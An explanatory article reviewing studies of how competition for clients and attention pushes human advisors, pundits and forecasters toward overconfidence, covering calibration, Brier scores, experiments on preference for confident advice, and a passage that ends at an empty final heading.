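# How competition pushes advisors and forecasters toward overconfidence

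## What is overconfidence, and how could competition produce it?

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Psychologists have measured it since at least the 1970s, mostly in people answering quiz questions on their own. Psychologists and economists also study people whose living depends partly on how sure they sound, such as consultants, pundits, economic forecasters, stock analysts and managers in line for promotion. They compete for clients, audiences or posts, and the people choosing among them often cannot check what each candidate knows. If those people take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic, candidates can improve their chances of being chosen by overstating their certainty.

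Suppose a shopkeeper is thinking of leasing premises beside a planned railway station and wants to know whether the station will open within two years. Two consultants have read the same documents, which justify a probability of 70%, but one says 70% and the other says 95%. The shopkeeper can hire only one of them, has no record of their past forecasts, and can't tell that they have the same information, so the consultant who said 95% sounds better informed. The outcome may not correct this impression. If the station opens on time, which has a 70% chance of happening, 95% looks like the better forecast. If it doesn't, the consultant can blame bad luck, since 95% is not 100%. The shopkeeper would need to see a series of the consultant's forecasts to detect the exaggeration.

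### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims an 80% probability, about 80% of them turn out true. If a forecaster makes 20 forecasts at 90% and 14 come true, the hit rate is 70% and the calibration gap is 20 percentage points. Twenty forecasts is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain this gap. If the forecasts were independent and each really had a 90% chance, 14 or fewer would come true in only about one in a hundred such series.

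The standard single-number measure of such a record is the Brier score, which goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Each of the 14 hits at 90% contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the six misses contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the forecaster had said 70% every time, the hits would have contributed 0.09 each and the misses 0.49, for an average of 0.21. Saying 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, so by this measure the extra 20 points of confidence erased the forecaster's entire advantage over someone who knew nothing.

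The algebra is short. If events come true with frequency q and the forecaster always states p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is uncertainty that the forecaster cannot reduce by changing his forecast. The second is the calibration gap, squared. Since the second term is zero only when p equals q, a forecaster gets his best expected score by stating the probability he believes. This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Over many questions like the one about the station, the consultant who says 70% would average 0.21 and the one who says 95% would average about 0.27.

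Good forecasting requires more than good calibration. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) gave an example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42. (Brier counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores are double the modern ones.) The actual forecasts got a better score, 0.19, because they separated the wet occasions from the dry ones. Brier added that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1. A client can therefore reasonably hope for a confident advisor, but wants that confidence to come from knowledge and cannot see whether it does.

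### Three different errors under one name

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers use "overconfidence" for three errors that need not occur together. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's answer or estimate is right. In their example, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five out of ten, but 20 of them scored above five. This is overprecision even though the students are too sure that they did badly, which is hardly what most people mean by overconfidence.

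The distinctions matter because overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 ten-question quizzes of varying difficulty. On the hard quizzes, people got 0.71 questions right on average and believed they had got 1.50, yet they rated themselves too low against other people. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores (8.64 against a true 8.86) and rated themselves too high against others. Moore and Healy attribute the pattern to imperfect information rather than vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less, so they guess scores close to what they expected beforehand, especially for others. For example, someone who expects to get five right might take a very hard quiz and get one. She might reasonably guess two for herself and three for a stranger who also got one. She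 has then overestimated her score and placed herself below a person she tied with.

Overprecision showed no such reversal. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible scores, and the ranges that held about 90% of their probability contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. The shortfall appeared at every level of difficulty. Moore and Healy acknowledge that it can't be explained by guesses leaning toward prior expectations. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues attribute it more to faulty arithmetic than to poor self-knowledge, arguing that people know there is much they don't know but don't spread their probability widely enough to allow for it.

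A researcher who compares the probabilities advisors attach to their answers with how often those answers are right is measuring a mixture of overestimation and overprecision. Moore and Healy point out that nobody can separate the two question by question, since being too sure of an answer also means overrating one's performance on it. Experiments with people who sell advice, scorecards for pundits and tests of a chatbot's stated certainty all measure this mixture when they use this method. Evidence on managers is more varied. In *Overconfidence in Labor Markets*, Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa (2020) classify it as overestimation when chief executives hold their stock options too long, because this suggests an inflated view of their power to raise the share price. They link overplacement to the choice to be paid by tournament, where reward depends on beating others. Forecast ranges that are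 too narrow count as overprecision.

Some behaviour that looks overconfident fits none of these categories. An analyst who predicts profits far above everyone else's forecasts is bold, and perhaps optimistic. Whether she is overconfident depends on how sure she is and how often such forecasts turn out to be right.

### What people say, what they think, and who gets chosen

Expressed confidence is the certainty an advisor states, and held confidence is the certainty the advisor privately has. A client hears only expressed confidence. The consultant who told the shopkeeper 95% may privately think 70%, in which case his held confidence is accurate and his statement exaggerates it by 25 points, or he may sincerely believe 95%, in which case the whole error is in his judgment. Brier was already worried about this gap in 1950, when he wrote that a badly designed scoring system can lead a forecaster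 to predict something other than what he expects.

To measure held confidence, researchers usually remove the audience and pay for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. In Moore and Healy's experiment, a participant earned 1 + 2p − w dollars for each set of predictions, where p was the probability given to the score that actually occurred and w was the sum of the squares of all the probabilities stated. Stating complete certainty earned $2 if right and nothing if wrong. Under that formula, a consultant who is 70% confident on the station question would expect to earn $1.58 by saying so and about $1.46 by saying 95%, a difference of about 12 cents in favor of honesty.

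If a client also offers a $10 fee, and saying 95% instead of 70% raises the consultant's chance of being hired from 50% to 60%, the exaggeration adds a dollar in expected fees. That outweighs the 12 cents he loses on accuracy, so he states the higher number. This is an incentive effect, in which the same person states more certainty because it pays. People's actual confidence could also rise if they come to believe their own sales talk, but a change in the stated number alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

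Competition can also increase overconfidence through selection, without changing how any advisor speaks. Suppose 100 advisors are all right 70% of the time, but half habitually say they are 70% confident and the other half say 90%. Their average stated confidence is 80%, which is 10 points too high. Clients then hire 50 of them, 10 from the cautious half and 40 from the confident half. Average stated confidence among the hired advisors is 86%, so the excess has grown from 10 points to 16 although every advisor speaks as before. Someone who surveyed only the hired advisors would find the 16-point excess but could not tell how it arose. To separate selection from the effect of incentives, a researcher has to observe the same people with and without the incentive, or compare those who got the job with those who did not.

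Selecting confident people has lasting effects only if they stay confident. If overconfidence varied by day and question, an advisor whose confidence won one assignment would have no advantage in winning the next. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) note that correlations between single measures of overconfidence tend to be modest. But when they analysed many measures together, they found a stable trait with a core common to overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Promotion systems could therefore select for overconfidence, though this finding does not show that they do.

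### Overconfidence with no client in the room

People are overconfident even before a client is involved, which makes the effect of competition harder to study. The most striking evidence is in *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), which drew on more than 13,300 forecasts by chief financial officers of American companies, collected in 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011. Each survey asked for the return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. These low and high figures form an 80% interval, so the actual return should fall inside it about 80% of the time, but it did so only 36.3% of the time. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of yearly returns since 1950 had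 spanned 42.2 points.

The shortfall of more than 40 points is well beyond chance. The 13,300 forecasts are far from independent, since all the finance chiefs in a given quarter face the same market, but Ben-David and colleagues allowed for this overlap and put the standard error at 7.8 points. The period also included a historic crash, yet even in the calm stretch from mid-2003 to late 2006, only 59% of outcomes fell inside the intervals. Bad arithmetic does not seem to be the cause either, since finance chiefs who did poorly on a mental calculation about compound growth gave intervals no narrower than the rest.

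*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data and found that the average forecast and the average actual return were both about 5%, so the finance chiefs were not too optimistic on average. But their intervals were far too narrow, and over the whole period only 31.5% of actual returns fell inside them. Experience helped only a little. After a miss, the typical executive widened the next interval by about two percentage points, when something nearer 25 or 30 was needed.

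Survey respondents had no client to win and did not have to give their names, although about half did. But finance chiefs are a poor sample of people unaffected by competition, because they have already won a string of promotions. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Goel and Thakor that overconfident risk-takers end up either at the top or out of a job, so the narrow intervals might partly reflect selection years earlier. Moore and Healy's participants are better evidence because nobody had promoted them for their confidence. They competed on quiz scores, but a confident prediction earned them money only if it was accurate, and they were still overprecise.

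The starting level of overconfidence also varies with the task. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of American economic forecasters. The forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed analyzed the same survey and found that the results depended on how far ahead the forecasts were. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times the variance the forecasters had implied, so the typical miss was about 1.4 to 2 times what they had allowed for. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio fell below one, meaning the forecasters were underconfident on average. The estimates are imprecise,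 and for inflation he could not rule out good calibration at any horizon.

Finding that advisors with rivals are overconfident does not show that competition made them so. If advisors facing rivals overstate their accuracy by 25 points, and similar advisors answering the same questions without rivals overstate theirs by 17, competition accounts for eight of the 25 points. A fair test needs a comparison group that has no rivals but answers the same questions and receives the same pay for accuracy. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, made this kind of comparison and found that advisors were overconfident in both conditions, but more so when they had to compete.

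## Do clients prefer the more confident advisor?

The consultant who told the shopkeeper 95% gave up 12 cents of accuracy pay for a better chance at a $10 fee, which made sense only if the higher number attracts clients. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does, largely because they compare different things.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated. The other was overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities than his accuracy justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, the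 advisors judged 24 stocks and got the direction right equally often, and two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

An advisor who gives a stock a 70% chance of rising predicts the same direction as one who gives it 95%. If both were right on 17 of the 24 stocks, an advisor who always said 70% would be almost perfectly calibrated, while one who always said 95% would be 24 points too confident. If two equally good advisors would otherwise split the clients evenly, winning two thirds of them raises the exaggerator's chance of a $10 fee from 50% to 67%, a gain of about $1.67, which is far more than 12 cents. However, students answering a question about fictional advisors may not choose as they would with their own money.

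### Why confidence passes for knowledge

In the second and third experiments, the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought each advisor was. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls the students thought each advisor had made, although both had made the same number. Both beliefs were related to which advisor the students preferred. Price and Stone concluded that people rely on the confidence heuristic.

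Choosing the more confident advisor is reasonable when confidence usually reflects knowledge. Suppose half of all consultants are well informed, claim 90% confidence, and are right 90% of the time, while the other half claim 60% and are right 60% of the time. A client who hires a confident consultant gains 30 percentage points of accuracy over one who hires a less confident consultant. Now suppose half of the poorly informed consultants start claiming 90% too. A third of the confident consultants are then bluffing, but the confident group is still right 80% of the time, so the client should still hire from it. Stated confidence stops helping the client choose only when all the poorly informed consultants bluff.

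In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out that confidence and accuracy often went together in earlier studies where advisors expressed their natural confidence, so following the confident ones may have been rational. They also describe a slightly different explanation, in which people presume that an advisor is well calibrated until they see evidence otherwise. Both explanations predict that clients prefer the more confident advisor before any results are known. Their predictions differ once clients can check the advice, and confident advisors who turn out to be wrong can then lose their credibility.

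Two features of the stock experiments may have made confidence look more attractive than it usually is. First, each stock could only rise or not rise. Sah and colleagues note that on such questions an advisor can stand out only by giving an extreme probability, whereas an advisor estimating a quantity can be very sure of a middling figure. The students may therefore have been rewarding decisiveness as well as confidence. Second, the students had little except the probabilities to go on. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, expect the confidence heuristic to matter most when arguments are hard to formulate, because a person who knows the answer can sometimes persuade others without sounding confident. Clients who ask advisors for their reasons might also discover that the more confident advisor has the same information as the other.

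### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

Clients react differently depending on how an advisor admits uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, most of whom predicted the results of that day's sports games. The researchers took the advice from betting markets, so it was always good, and varied its wording. Some advisors began with "I am not sure, but". Separately, some predicted flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, while others gave the Cubs a 57% chance. In most of the studies, participants rated the quality of the advice.

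Participants sharply marked down advisors who said they were not sure, but did not mark down advice for being uncertain. According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post that quotes the results, participants rated "a 57% chance" and "about a 57% chance" above the flat prediction, and "I am 57% confident" the same as the flat prediction. The exception was "probably", which they rated lower. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) adds that participants did not mark down advice that called the Cubs "more likely" to win.

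A stated probability is more useful to a client than "I am not sure." It tells a bettor whether a game is close to a coin toss (57%) or has a clear favorite (90%). "I am not sure" could describe either game, and it suggests that another advisor might know more. So people can dislike vague advice without disliking uncertainty that an advisor has quantified. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants didn't mind "more likely," which is about as vague as "probably."

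How clients judge an advisor who admits uncertainty may depend partly on whether the uncertainty seems to lie in the event or in the advisor. Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, had 259 people read about leaders choosing between two options, such as two innovation projects. Some leaders said "I am quite uncertain" which option had the greater promise, and others said "It is quite uncertain". Participants rated the leaders who said "I am" almost one standard deviation less competent. When the leaders were certain, the wording made no difference. But in a second experiment, with 221 people, the gap for leaders who went ahead and chose an option was less than a third as large and could have been due to chance. Saying "It is uncertain" therefore seems safer, but how much safer is unclear.

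In the last two of their 2018 studies, Gaertig and Simmons asked participants to choose between an advisor who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate chance. 82.4% chose the advisor who gave a chance when that advisor came second, and about 84% did when that advisor came first. These majorities are larger than Price and Stone's and seem to show the opposite preference.

Gaertig and Simmons compared honest probabilities with flat predictions, which does not support their broader conclusion that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. An advisor can also exaggerate by inflating a probability. If he says 95% where the evidence supports 70%, he can appear both candid about uncertainty and well informed. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's studies, the preference for probabilities over flat predictions grew as the stated probability rose, which suggests that advisors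 still benefit from stating a higher number. Price and Stone compared two sets of probabilities, and participants preferred the inflated set. The two findings are compatible if clients like advisors to give probabilities and also like those probabilities to be high.

### Advice with a confidence interval

Advisors who forecast quantities can also express uncertainty by putting a range around their best guess. Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), tested whether such ranges affect how likely people are to follow advice, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In a typical study, participants predicted the total points in each of several football games and then saw a forecast from a statistical model. Half saw only the model's best guess, say 45 points. The other half also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and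 60 points. Participants then chose whether to submit the model's guess or their own, and earned more if the forecast they submitted was close.

The interval made the advice more popular in 11 of the 12 studies, and in seven of those the difference was statistically significant. In the sports studies the gain averaged about three percentage points. These are five of the results:

| Task | Participants | Chose advice without interval | Chose advice with interval |
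|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basketball scores, one choice covering all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Baseball hits | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Baseball hits, random advice from a human advisor | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Football points | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Other people's survey answers, 75% interval | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% |

The baseball study with random advice shows that stating a range can give a forecaster credibility he doesn't deserve. Participants' own guesses were closer to the truth than the advisor's, yet they followed his advice more often when it included a range.

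In the survey study, participants rated the advisor's accuracy at 5.37 on a nine-point scale when they saw only a best guess and at 5.67 when the same best guess came with a 75% interval. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people find a forecaster more credible for taking uncertainty into account. They also suggest that an interval may help people notice when their own guess is far off. When participants' own predictions fell outside the 95% interval, showing them the interval raised the share who chose the advice from 36.3% to 46.3%. When their predictions fell inside it, the share fell slightly, from 31.7% to 28.2%, which could be chance. This pattern fits the second explanation, but participants rated the accuracy of their own predictions about the same whether or not they saw an interval. If the second explanation is right, this part of the benefit comes from clients comparing the advice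 with their own guess, so it may not help an advisor who is competing with another advisor.

The studies also did not test the exaggeration that would most tempt an ambitious advisor, which is giving too narrow a range for the stated probability. In the survey study, some participants read that there was a 75% chance the answer lay between 50 and 62, and others that there was a 95% chance it lay between 46 and 66. The two groups followed the advice about equally often, 40.6% and 40.8% of the time. But the wider range came with the higher probability, so both estimates expressed about the same uncertainty. An overprecise advisor would claim 95% for the range from 50 to 62. The results show that advisors can give an honest interval without losing influence, but not whether a dishonestly narrow one would gain them more.

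### Which questions and which clients

Clients may expect more precision when they think somebody could know the answer. In *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) had 700 people imagine hiring a stock trader. Five candidates predicted a drug company's share price a month ahead, with predictions varying from exactly $575 to anywhere between $495 and $655. Participants also saw a chart of the investment's past performance, in either absolute terms, meant to make the price look knowable, or relative terms, meant to make it look random. Those who saw the relative chart leaned more toward candidates who gave ranges.

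Another of their studies had 199 people judge estimates of the total score in two basketball games, one already played and one due that night. People preferred narrow estimates for the finished game, but ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide for the coming one. The exact figure offered for the finished game was the true score, so some participants may have recognised a correct answer. Even so, the pattern helps explain why Gaertig and Simmons, who mostly used upcoming games, found that people accept ranges. It explains Price and Stone's result less well, because many people think of share prices as partly random. Both advisors in that study also gave probabilities, so the students weren't choosing between an exact figure and a range.

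Clients also differ in how they interpret an advisor's confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did worse on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did better rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, and tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence.

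That difference disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain. For example, a reflective client need not distrust a forecaster who is almost sure that a champion will beat a beginner. Confidence seems to put such clients off when it exceeds what the situation could support, which they can judge only if they have some idea of how predictable the outcome is.

Thoughtful clients do not always see through exaggeration. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a higher need for cognition, meaning a taste for effortful thinking, were if anything more likely to prefer the extreme advisor. Distrust of high confidence has been linked to a different trait, the tendency to stop and check a tempting answer, but not to enjoyment of thinking.

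Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors who made several predictions looked more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if they were less confident on average. This is a sensible cue, since a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones will not give the same chance of rain every day. An advisor who wants to impress clients may therefore do better to sound very sure about some questions and doubtful about others than to say 95% every time, though he can vary his numbers this way without knowing anything more.

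The effect of an advisor's confidence also depends on how sure the client is. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026) had 203 Americans estimate the number of animals in a picture, see another participant's estimate and confidence rating, and then revise their answer. The study measured how much of the distance to the peer's estimate each participant moved. Participants who were unsure of their own estimate moved 12 percentage points further toward a confident peer than toward an unsure one, compared with five points for those who were sure. An experiment with 213 people predicting state results in the 2020 American election found a similar but smaller contrast. People who pay for advice are often unsure themselves, so they may be the easiest to sway, although the peers in these experiments were not selling anything.

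### Does it matter that advisors stand side by side?

Gradassi and colleagues' participants saw only one peer at a time, so confidence can earn influence even without a rival for comparison. Comparison also doesn't always favor the more confident advisor. Palmeira and Heath found the same reversal among reflective people whether those people judged one forecaster or chose between several. In Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 studies, participants who only rated advice liked probabilities as much as flat predictions or somewhat more, but when participants had to choose between advisors, more than four in five picked the one who gave a probability. Ratings and choices are not on the same scale, but when people must choose between two advisors, even a mild preference means that one wins and the other gets nothing.

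The consultant who gives the 95% forecast about the station therefore has a good chance of being hired. He avoids the penalty for sounding unsure because he has stated a probability, and an opening date seems like something a well-informed person could know. The shopkeeper is also unsure, which is why he is hiring a consultant. The rival's best chance is that the shopkeeper knows how often railway projects run late and asks how anyone could be that certain.

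## What happens when advisors compete to sell their advice?

Most of the experiments on clients' preferences used invented advisors, so they could not show whether real advisors notice that confidence sells, or whether having a rival makes them exaggerate more. Radzevick and Moore used real people as both advisors and clients.

### A market in weight guesses

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, the researchers paid some participants, called guessers, to estimate people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, a guesser bought advice from one of four advisors. Before choosing, the guesser could see how confident each advisor was, but not the advisor's estimate.

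Suppose one advisor thinks the man in the photograph weighs 165 pounds and is 60% sure, while another thinks he weighs 190 and is 90% sure. The guesser sees only how sure each advisor is. Hiding the estimates makes sense in a market for information, because a buyer who has seen the answer doesn't need to pay for it. But it also stops the guesser from comparing 190 pounds with the photograph and concluding that the surer advisor is wrong, so confidence probably mattered more here than it would for a consultant who has to explain his reasoning.

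The advisors were overconfident, and their confidence helped them sell their advice. The paper's abstract gives the direction of each result but no figures for confidence, accuracy or sales, and it does not describe how confidence changed over the eight rounds. Gaertig and Simmons argued in 2018 that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, but their 2023 paper lists this experiment among the evidence that partly supports advisors' belief in such an incentive.

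### One advisor, one customer

The advisors in the four-advisor market might have been just as overconfident without competitors, as long as they had something to sell. To test this, Radzevick and Moore ran another study in which they paired each advisor with a single customer, so the advisor still had to make a sale but had no competitors. These advisors were also overconfident, and their overconfidence again helped them sell, but the advisors who faced competition were even more overconfident.

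Competing for a fee might lead both consultants in the railway example to say 100%, even though both believe that the station has a 70% chance of opening on time. Under the accuracy payment described earlier, a consultant who states a probability s instead of 0.7 loses 2(s − 0.7)² dollars on average. Suppose the shopkeeper hires whoever states the higher number and tosses a coin if they tie. If both say 70%, each has an even chance of the $10 fee. A consultant who says 71% instead is certain to get it, at an average cost of two hundredths of a cent. The rival can then say 72%. Each additional percentage point costs at most about 1.2 cents, so neither has a reason to stop before 100%. When both say 100%, each again has an even chance of the fee but loses 18 cents in accuracy pay on average.

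A consultant without a rival has less reason to raise his forecast. If the shopkeeper will pay for any forecast of at least 80%, the consultant says 80%, loses two cents, and gains nothing by going higher. He is overconfident by 10 points, compared with 30 for the competing pair. Real clients don't follow such a fixed rule, and some distrust very high confidence, so real advisors will probably stop short of 100%.

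Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe the same process among politicians as a "confidence arms race". They point out that if every candidate expresses maximal confidence, voters can no longer use confidence to tell the candidates apart. The article extends the idea to politics but isn't an independent test of it, because it is a review and Moore ran the original experiments.

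Removing the rivals also changes what an advisor stands to gain. An advisor in an open market may sell to several guessers or to none, while a paired advisor can make at most one sale. The extra overconfidence is therefore the combined effect of everything that comes with rivalry. Some of it may come from the larger possible winnings and some from seeing other people's numbers.

### Selling and merely being heard

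Other research supports the finding that selling advice raises confidence even without a rival. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2022) ran four experiments and a survey of professional advisors. Advisors expressed more overconfidence than people who made judgments in private, even after recipients had punished them for it. They inflated their confidence when they were conscious that others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their own interests. Van Zant attributes this to deliberate self-promotion.

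An audience alone does not seem to be enough to make people overstate their confidence. In *Self-Presentation*, Cao and Papadokonstantaki gave an intelligence test to 484 people at Washington University in St. Louis, in groups of three to five. Participants, who had nothing to sell, then reported how likely they were to have scored in the top half, once privately to the experimenters and once to the rest of their group. About 18% gave the group a higher number than they had given in private, and 21% gave a lower one.

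Participants shifted the numbers they told the group toward the middle. The researchers estimated that someone who privately put their chance of being in the top half at 20% would tell the group about 29% on average, and someone who privately said 90% would report about 81%. Participants who lowered their numbers wrote that they did not want to look arrogant. Some understated their chances even after the experimenters had told them in confidence that they were definitely in the top half. Modesty may matter less to advisors, because claiming to know a stranger's weight is less awkward than claiming to be cleverer than the people in the room. In a third task, where participants judged which of two suitcases cost more, fewer of them adjusted their numbers, and those who did were about as likely to raise them as to lower them.

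Competition can also reward exaggeration when there is no client. *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence* compared a setting where players could deter competitors by overstating their ability with one without that incentive. Overconfidence persisted only in the first setting. This is consistent with Radzevick and Moore's view that the incentive matters, though here players exaggerated to rivals rather than clients.

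### When some advisors know more than others

If all four advisors are about equally good at guessing weights, a guesser loses little by picking the most confident one. In a further study, Radzevick and Moore found that competition still increased overconfidence when advisors varied in quality, even though competition might be expected to work better there because good advisors can stand out.

Differences in quality can give both well-informed and poorly informed consultants a reason to exaggerate. Once the consultants who are right 60% of the time claim to be right 90% of the time, those who really are right 90% of the time have a motive to claim 100%, since 90% no longer sets them apart.

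How much exaggeration hurts the buyer depends on how much each advisor exaggerates. For example, an honest well-informed advisor might say 90% and an honest poorly informed one 60%. If both add 10 points, the buyer still picks the right advisor but trusts the advice too much. If the poorly informed advisor adds 40 points and the well-informed one adds 10, both say 100% and the buyer can't tell them apart. Competition raised overconfidence in the experiment, but we can't tell from that result alone which of these happened.

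Radzevick and Moore also studied how advisors used confidence strategically and how buyers interpreted it. If buyers had fully expected advisors to exaggerate, they could have discounted every claim enough that sounding more confident would not have increased sales. Confidence did help advisors sell, so buyers evidently did not discount it that much.

Buyers may also value confidence because they believe it improves performance, whatever the advisor knows. Moore and Bazerman describe an experiment in which Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Moore gave people a math test, then told some at random that they had done very well and others that they had done poorly. The two groups performed similarly on a second test, but observers bet money on the confident group even though they knew that chance had decided who felt confident. The observers could not have taken confidence as a sign of ability,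 so they seem to have thought that confidence itself makes people perform better, and they lost money as a result.

### Competing to be heard

Many experts compete for attention before anyone considers paying them. In *Confidence and Communication*, Grabova (2023) tested how this competition affects whether experts speak. She gave 474 people, mostly undergraduates, a reasoning test at a Berlin laboratory, then put them in groups of two experts and one decision maker. The decision maker needed to know which of two answers was correct. The expert with the higher test score received the correct answer, and the other received one picked by coin toss, but neither knew which of them had scored higher.

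Each expert chose whether to pass his answer on. If exactly one did, the decision maker saw that answer. Otherwise, the computer picked one of the two at random. The decision maker then stated how likely the advice was to be right. All three could win the same €8 prize, and a more accurate assessment improved their odds, so the experts had a reason to let the better-informed one give the advice. In one condition, Grabova added a competing motive by paying an extra €2 to the expert whose answer reached the decision maker.

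In theory this small bonus should have had a large effect. Without it, an expert should speak only if he thinks he is more likely than not to be the better scorer. With a bonus of Y on top of a shared prize of X, the cut-off in Grabova's model falls to

0.5 − Y / (2X(μ − 0.5)),

where μ is the decision maker's confidence in the advice. If both experts speak regardless, the advice is right 75% of the time, so μ is 0.75. With €2 and €8, the cut-off is then zero, and even an expert who is sure that he knows less should speak.

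The bonus raised the share of experts who passed on their answers from 50% to 64%. This is well short of what the model allows, and the 14-point gap is only suggestive because the condition without a bonus had just 86 experts. With the bonus, experts' decisions to speak also depended less on how well they thought they had done. The table compares these two conditions with two others, one in which Grabova told experts which of them had scored higher and one with an easy reasoning test, which made them more confident. The last column is calculated from how often each expert spoke alone.

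| Condition | Better-informed expert spoke | Worse-informed expert spoke | Chance that the advice was right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard test, no bonus | 51% | 49% | 76% |
| Hard test, €2 for being heard | 67% | 60% | 77% |
| Easy test, no bonus | 98% | 67% | 83% |
| Hard test, experts told who scored higher | 100% | 17% | 96% |

Competition for attention did not make the advice worse, but the advice had little room to get worse. After the hard test, the better-informed experts were hardly more likely to speak than the others, and picking the speaker by coin toss would have given correct advice 75% of the time. A bonus might harm the advice more in a group whose members already know who should talk. Raising experts' confidence with the easy test improved the advice, because many of the people it encouraged to speak were well informed and had been too modest.

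Grabova asked the experts privately how likely they were to have scored higher, but the experts could not tell the decision maker how sure they were. Her results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Radzevick and Moore's findings on the confidence that advisors express to clients. Both studies do support the more general point that rewarding people for being chosen weakens the link between what they know and what they signal. Speaking up is one such signal, and Moore and Bazerman list speaking first and speaking more among the signs of confidence that are easy to fake.

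In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) hired 149 professional freelance writers to summarize research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate, and collected 595 summaries. All the writers could earn a $5 bonus, but the conditions varied. Some earned it if a reader could answer questions about the research, others if the reader chose to read more, and the rest if the reader thought the summary would be among the most shared.

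The writers who were paid for attention left more out, especially about how the research was done, and used more than twice as many exclamation and question marks, but they did not get more facts wrong. Readers who saw only their summaries scored six to seven percentage points lower on questions about the research. Readers of these summaries were also more likely to think that doctors officially recommended the behavior in question, although in four of the five cases the research was only suggestive.

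When a summary leaves out the sample and method, the finding looks more certain to readers, which resembles overconfidence. But a writer can drop these details because they are dull, and Serra-Garcia did not measure how certain the summaries sounded. Her results suggest that experts who compete for attention may mislead people by leaving out details, which a test of stated probabilities would not detect.

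### How far the results carry

Guessing strangers' weights from photographs is a useful laboratory task because every answer can be checked. However, the guessers could look at the same photograph as the advisors, whereas people usually hire consultants who know things they don't. Clients who depend more on an advisor might be swayed more by his confidence, but they might also have more at stake and ask harder questions.

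A reputation in the weight market could last for eight rounds at most. Consultants who expect to meet the same clients for 20 years have more to lose from a run of confident mistakes. In the railway example, 95% was tempting because the fee was worth much more than the accuracy pay. The prospect of future business would narrow that gap if clients kept track of errors. But Van Zant found that advisors stayed overconfident after recipients punished them, which is a reason not to count on reputation to curb overconfidence, although that evidence also comes from experiments.

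Professional writers responded to a $5 bonus, so students are not the only people who respond to such rewards. Serra-Garcia's experiment did not test whether professionals inflate the probabilities they state in order to beat a rival.

The gap between the competitive and paired markets is also an average over all the advisors, so the extra confidence could have come from those who were winning customers and trying to extend their lead, or from those who were losing customers and trying to catch up. Researchers have to follow a rivalry trial by trial to tell which.

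## Why do ignored advisors exaggerate more than chosen ones?

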